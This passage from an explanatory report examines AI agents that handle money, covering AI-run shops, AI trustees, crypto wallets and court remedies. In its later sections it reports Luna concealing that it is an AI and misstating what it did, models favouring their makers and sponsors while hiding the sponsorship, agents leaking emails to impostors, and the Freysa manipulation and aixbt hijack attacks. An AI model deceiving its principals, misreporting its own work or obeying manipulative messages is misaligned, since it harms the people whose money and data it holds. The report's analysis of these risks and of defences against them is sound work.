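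The statute removes a defence, but the client must still prove the rest of the claim. It also does not make owners pay a company's debts, so winning against Helm 417 would still bring in only €10,000. The developer is the defendant most likely to have money, but the law on developers' liability is unsettled. Makers of defective products can often be liable without proof of carelessness, but courts are unsure whether AI models count as products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The institute, which Aguirre leads, has drafted a model bill to bring frontier AI companies under the states' product liability laws.

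AB 316 is better suited to regulating M-corps than the bans on AI personhood that at least four American states have passed. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes Idaho's and Utah's bans as a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals, nature and conscious machines. An M-corp does not need AI personhood, because the law would treat it as an ordinary company. It would also gain little from registering abroad, because the internal affairs rule does not normally govern harm to outsiders.

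### Paid to be the human in charge

Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to name a person who really controls it and answers for its conduct, whether the company was formed in the country or only trades there. They also propose a national register of AI agents, in which an identifier like a licence plate would link each agent to a human supervisor. They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human.

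This could go wrong if a director asks for less than the €1 million in the earlier example to run a 10 per cent risk of prison. Someone with fewer prospects might accept €50,000, which would leave the software with an average gain of €750,000. When nobody expects punishment, the fee can fall much further, as Mossack Fonseca's reported $150 a year suggests.

Some laws treat people as company officers even if they aren't registered as such. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a company's officers in Australia include anyone who takes part in its decisions or can significantly affect its financial standing. Like the BVI's rules on shadow directors, this definition would cover Lund if he gave the software its orders while a clerk held the title. If Lund had died, only the clerk could be punished.

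Limiting how many companies one person can answer for would help deter splitting. Cayman already requires a licence for anyone who directs twenty or more regulated funds. If twenty were an absolute maximum, the owner of Helm 1 to Helm 1,000 would need fifty stand-ins. At €20,000 each, they would add €1 million a year to the cost of splitting, which is now almost free. That is €1,000 per company, a tenth of its capital. But the limit would hardly deter someone who needed only a few companies for a very profitable fraud.

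A regulator could also test whether the accountable human has any control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes testing staff at AI companies who approve AI agents' plans by measuring the share of deliberately flawed proposals they reject. For Helm 417, an inspector could insert ten requests to pay a supplier that does not exist. A supervisor who approved all ten would not be in control.

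Honest supervisors would sometimes fail too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. So a failed test would not prove that someone had taken money to pose as a supervisor. The regulator might not need to prove it, because in either case the company lacks the human control that Hoel and Aguirre want to require, and the regulator could suspend its right to trade.

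Testing works only where an authority has power over the company, and Hoel and Aguirre leave open how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. They suggest that updated FATF standards could cut M-corps off from banks. Arbel and colleagues expect some A-corps to look for lax jurisdictions, and would attach conditions to the companies' access to computing power and American customers. Experiments by Findley and colleagues found that banks were poor at telling risky shell companies from safe ones. Software that kept its money in cryptocurrency might not need a bank, but it would still need computing power.

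## AI agents that already handle money

Some AI agents already have money to spend. One manages a shop in San Francisco using an ordinary bank account, and a social media chatbot became famous for a cryptocurrency wallet that was briefly worth millions. Neither is a trustee, but both raise questions that would apply to any AI trustee, such as who can move the money and whether a court could get it back.

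### Luna and Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI safety by letting models run real businesses, opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the books, candles and games to sell, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Luna and its subordinate agents can use the shop's bank account, email, accounts and security cameras, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*.

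In an interview, Luna claimed to "own" the shop (Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*). But Andon Labs signed the lease and provided the money, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company also formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay. Legally, the business belongs to Andon Labs, and Luna is a tool with unusually wide permissions. Andon Labs can also change the model that runs Luna, a freedom Dahl would not normally have with Reis. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, and a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* from December shows Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's tablet.

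Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post that Luna generated, claims that Luna approves orders without asking a human first and turns to a "Board" when its tools fail. An SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) thought that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. Both accounts may be right, because Andon Labs seems to leave ordinary purchases to Luna and step in on serious matters such as dismissals.

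In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it made the recommendation after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Weavering directors had also made a sensible rule, to check the investment limits at every meeting, and then failed to follow it, but Luna had Andon Labs to remind it of its policy.

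The shop has lost money. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After about four months, just under $62,000 of the $100,000 remained, Schäfer reports. Luna had sold 800 items for about $25,000 and used about $26,000 of computing power. It priced one book at $48, although the label underneath gave the usual price as $25. The staff also overruled its plan to do without price tags, which would have required customers to phone it for prices.

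The real loss is probably larger than the balance shows. If the AI bill came out of the $100,000, only about $37,000 went on everything else. Rent, reportedly $7,500 a month, would have taken $30,000 of that, leaving about $7,000 for the stock and four months' wages for two people. Andon Labs must be paying some of the wages, rent or computing costs separately.

### Truth Terminal and its wallet

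Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and developer from New Zealand, launched in 2024 and that posts on the social network X. That July the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October a stranger created GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency inspired by the chatbot's posts. Truth Terminal promoted it, people sent tokens to its wallet, and by November GOAT's total market value was more than $1 billion. The chatbot's own holdings were worth millions of dollars on paper, and newspapers described it as the first AI millionaire.

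Anyone who has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a secret number, can spend what is in it. Ayrey had the key to Truth Terminal's wallet. The chatbot could express wishes about the money, but a person had to make the transfer, so Ayrey was closer to being a trustee than the chatbot was. A prudent trustee would normally have sold most of a holding as risky as GOAT early, and by the spring of 2025 GOAT had lost more than nine-tenths of its peak value. But people had bought GOAT because the chatbot promoted it, and a large sale from the chatbot's wallet could have crashed the price and led those buyers to sue.

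Ayrey intended a nonprofit, the Truth Collective, to hold the chatbot's wallet and the rights to the model until the law allows an AI to own property. A trust "for Truth Terminal" would probably fail in England, because a chatbot cannot be a beneficiary, but a Cayman STAR trust for a purpose such as "running the chatbot" might work.

If the people running the nonprofit spent the money on themselves, Truth Terminal could post about it on X but could not sue them. A court would act only if someone with legal standing, such as another director or a public official who supervises charities, brought the case.

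### Tornado Cash and programs that nobody can change

A court can order Ayrey to sign a transfer, but it has nobody to order in the case of Tornado Cash, a service for making cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 10 ether, into a smart contract that holds many people's deposits. The user keeps a secret code and later withdraws the same sum to a new address, using a mathematical proof which shows that the code matches one of the deposits without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to change these contracts, after a public procedure in which more than a thousand volunteers took part.

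In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The sanctions barred Americans from using it. Six users sued, and on 26 November 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favor in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

The Treasury's power came from a 1977 statute that lets the president block "property" in which foreigners have an interest. Judge Don Willett, writing for the court, reasoned in steps:

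1. Property, in its ordinary meaning, is something a person can own.
2. An owner can exclude other people from what they own.
3. Nobody can exclude anyone from the unchangeable contracts. Even after the sanctions, the North Korean hackers could go on using them.
4. So nobody can own the contracts, and they are not property that the Treasury can block.

The Treasury also argued that its regulations defined property to include contracts and services. Willett replied that a contract needs at least two parties, and that there was no one on the other side of these programs. He considered them tools that people use, not services that someone performs. He wrote that Congress should amend the 1977 statute if it was out of date.

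The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, and a district court then barred it from reimposing them. But a Dutch court had already sentenced one of Tornado Cash's developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

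The ruling interprets one statute, binds courts in only three states, and does not cover programs that someone can still change. It also applies only to the program and not to the money in it, since a depositor still owns the 10 ether. But its reasoning would be a problem for a founder who wanted an unchangeable program to serve as trustee. A program that nobody owns or controls cannot hold title for someone else, and a court trying to protect the beneficiaries would have no one to instruct.

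### What controlling an asset means

Suppose Henrik Dahl's trust includes €1 million in cryptocurrency and Anna Reis, the trustee, wants an AI agent to manage it. She has to decide what the agent can do without her.

The simplest way to let an AI agent handle money on a blockchain is to give it the private key. The blockchain accepts any payment with a valid signature, whether a person or a program produced it, and nobody can reverse the payment. The agent then has complete control of the funds, and so does anyone who copies the key from the server.

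A safer way is to keep the key in a separate program that signs only payments within fixed limits. Reis might allow up to €2,000 a day, and only to the children's landlord and two investment platforms. A fraudster who took over the agent for three days could then move at most €6,000, and could receive none of it unless he could also change the list of payees. Luna's corporate card offers similar protection, because a card company can set a limit and block a payment.

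Reis could also use a wallet that requires any two of three keys, held by the agent, Reis and a trust company, so that the agent could not move money alone. The agent and Reis would sign ordinary payments together. If the agent failed, Reis and the trust company could move the money without it. The arrangement would stop protecting the family if the trust company let the same model use its key, because the model would then control two of the three.

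Some computer chips have a sealed area, called a secure enclave, that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. An agent running in an enclave could create its own key there, and the chip could produce a certificate proving which program is running in the enclave. This is the closest software has come to holding money independently of any human. But in October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from the latest Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing under $1,000, though the attacker needs physical access to the machine. The operator can also turn the machine off, and the money is then lost for good unless a copy of the key exists elsewhere. Anyone who has that copy can also spend the money.

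### What a court could do

When a trustee misbehaves, courts have four main remedies. They can freeze the fund while the case continues, remove the trustee, transfer title to a new trustee, and order the old one to restore what the fund has lost. Since the Privy Council's decision in *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), the main consideration in removing a trustee has been the beneficiaries' welfare.

These remedies rely on intermediaries. If Reis refused to hand over the Lisbon house, a court could transfer it without her signature because the land registry would follow the order, and a bank would do the same with an account. A blockchain has no registrar to carry out such an order. English courts have accepted since 2019 that bitcoin can be property, and the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 removed a remaining doubt, but a judge still needs someone who can sign the transaction and who would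 face prison for refusing.

| Who can move the money | Can a court freeze it? | Can a court remove the AI? | Can a court transfer the money? | Who could have to repay a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company, through a bank (Luna) | Yes, through the bank | Yes, the company can switch it off | Yes | The company |
| One person with the key (Truth Terminal) | Only if that person obeys | Yes, that person can ignore it | Only if that person signs | That person or the nonprofit |
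| Any two of the agent, Reis and a trust company | Yes, if both humans stop signing | Yes, the other two can move the money | Yes, through the other two | Reis, as trustee |
| A sealed enclave with no spare key | Only by switching off the machine | Only in the same way | No | Whoever set it up, if at fault |
| A program nobody can change | Sometimes, through a token's issuer | No | No | Whoever set it up, if at fault |

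Some cryptocurrencies are issued by a company that can freeze them. In 2022, Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, froze about $75,000 of it in Tornado Cash's addresses, even though nobody could change Tornado Cash itself.

A court can also intervene when a program's makers are still able to change it. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered Oasis, a company that ran an application for managing cryptocurrency, to help recover money that a hacker had stolen a year earlier. Oasis's smart contract allowed updates, so the company could take about $225 million from the hacker's vault. A trust's beneficiaries would want this to be possible, though the owners of ordinary vaults might find it alarming. An enclave or an unchangeable program may impress a settlor who fears tampering, but it would also stop a court from helping Dahl's children.

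### How carefully agents manage money

Andon Labs began with a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine for a year over tens of thousands of steps. In late 2024 the models could barely keep a plan going, and one, Claude Sonnet 3.5, decided that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline, and each new generation has since raised the record (technews, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, 2026). That baseline came from a single person, so it is weak evidence of how well a good human manager would do.

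Agents running real vending machines improved in a similar way. The first one in Anthropic's office gave products away and refused good deals, but by late 2025 the best models could run the machines at a profit. Shops have proved harder because they have rent and wages to pay, and their managers must deal with staff, permits and suppliers.

Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, began with a Google Gemini model and $21,000. Within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 of food and drink, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited working memory, which caused Mona to forget earlier orders. In November the café still had fewer than ten purchases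 on most days, and Mona's computing often cost at least as much as the day's revenue, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026).

These results are a poor guide to how an agent would manage Dahl's shares. Most new shops struggle, and neither experiment had a human manager running an identical shop. The best human comparison is Lukas Petersson's remark, after Luna dismissed the late worker, that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Computing costs would also matter less. Luna's were $26,000 in four months, a rate of $78,000 a year. That is more than the shop can afford, but it is only about 0.2 per cent of a €40 million fund, which is less than many professional trustees charge.

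The memory failures are more relevant. A trust can last for decades, and a trustee that forgets it has already paid Emil's rent, or that Maja's loan is due, is in breach however well it reasons. Luna also tends to correct its mistakes only when a person points them out. A trust could appoint someone to do that, but in many offshore structures nobody checks the trustee's work.

Luna also did not tell job applicants at first that it was an AI, and admitted it only when pressed, for example when a candidate asked it to turn on its camera, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. It did not tell suppliers at first either. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an automatically generated summary, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the shop. A trustee must give the beneficiaries truthful accounts,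 so an agent that misreports its own actions would fail in a basic duty even if its investments did well.

### Whose side the agent is on

The companies that train and deploy a model can pull its loyalty away from the client, and researchers have begun to measure how far.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models protect their makers' reputations. It collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them using 25 prompts, and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own company's troubles more favourably than its rivals', and the result was very unlikely to be chance. The study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean a model that always defends its maker and always condemns the others.

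That bias is modest and concerns what models say about news, not what they do with money, but it took thousands of answers to detect. If a model slightly favoured its maker's partners when choosing investments, the Dahl children could read every decision and find each one reasonable. Reis could look for the pattern by giving the same choices to models from several companies and comparing the answers.

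The bias can be much stronger when whoever deploys the model asks for it. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes a test by Wu and colleagues (2026) of 23 models whose instructions favoured certain sponsors. Most recommended the sponsored product over a cheaper equivalent and hid the sponsorship from the user, and models even promoted payday loans. They did this mainly through omission and selective emphasis, without outright lies. A trustee who uses someone else's AI service usually can't see its instructions, so she should ask for a contract that lets her inspect them and forbids sponsorship.

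Human advisers don't set a high standard. In an American study published in 2012, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues sent actors posing as clients to financial advisers, who often pushed funds with higher fees even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. Mark Egan and colleagues found in 2019 that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. No experiment has compared human advisers and AI agents under the same conflict of interest with real money. The scale differs, however, because a model's hidden preference could affect every trust that uses the model.

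### Talking an agent out of its money

In late 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic put an AI-run vending machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Reporters soon persuaded the agent to give products away and to buy a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Retail Customer Experience. Luna, the agent that runs a San Francisco store, has done better in some encounters. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a customer who could not bargain it down or get it to reveal its profit margins, though one customer is a weaker test than a newsroom of people trying to break the machine.

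Freysa is an AI agent that its makers released in November 2024 as a public game. It controlled a wallet and had an instruction never to release the money, and anyone could pay a fee to send it a message trying to get the money out. It refused 481 times. The 482nd message tricked it into treating its function for sending money as one for receiving deposits, and it sent the player about $47,000. Refusing 481 of 482 fraudsters would be a good record for a human trustee, but fraudsters can make thousands of attempts against software at almost no cost, and only one has to succeed.

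Agents also struggle to recognise whom they work for. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, containing bank account numbers and medical records, to a non-owner who claimed the matter was urgent. In another case, the agent recognised that it should ask its owner first but complied anyway. Emil could try the same on an AI trustee by posing as Reis in a message and requesting an urgent payment. Andon Labs has opened Pion, the platform behind its shops, to outside businesses through a waiting list. Pion gives agents banking, email and phone access, so the same weakness could soon affect companies whose owners watch less closely.

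People fall for such tricks too. According to the FBI, Americans reported losing $2.77 billion in 2024 to criminals who took over or imitated business email accounts, usually to request a payment. The usual defence is to call the supposed sender on a known number before sending the money. Reis could build the same rule into the program that signs an agent's payments, so that the rule would apply even when the agent treated the message as genuine.

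### Stealing the keys, or the instructions

In March 2025 somebody got into the control panel of aixbt, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency, and queued instructions that made it send 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. A thief may therefore not need the key to a fund's wallet, and the fund is no safer than the account used to instruct its agent. If the agent writes its own logs, the theft might appear in them as an ordinary decision.

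Immutable programs carry a different risk because nobody can fix their flaws. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic gave AI models copies of 405 smart contracts that thieves had exploited in earlier years, and together the models found working attacks on 207. A company that can update its contract can fix such a flaw, but if Dahl's trust money were in an immutable program, it would remain open to attack.

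Shared signatures help less when the signers cannot tell what they are signing. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest theft of its kind. Bybit's wallet needed several human signatures. The hackers got them without stealing the signers' keys, by altering the software that displayed the transaction so that each signer saw a routine transfer and approved it. An agent that decoded the raw transaction might have noticed the difference. Reis could give that job to a second model, from a different company and on a separate computer, and refuse to sign any payment that the two models described differently.
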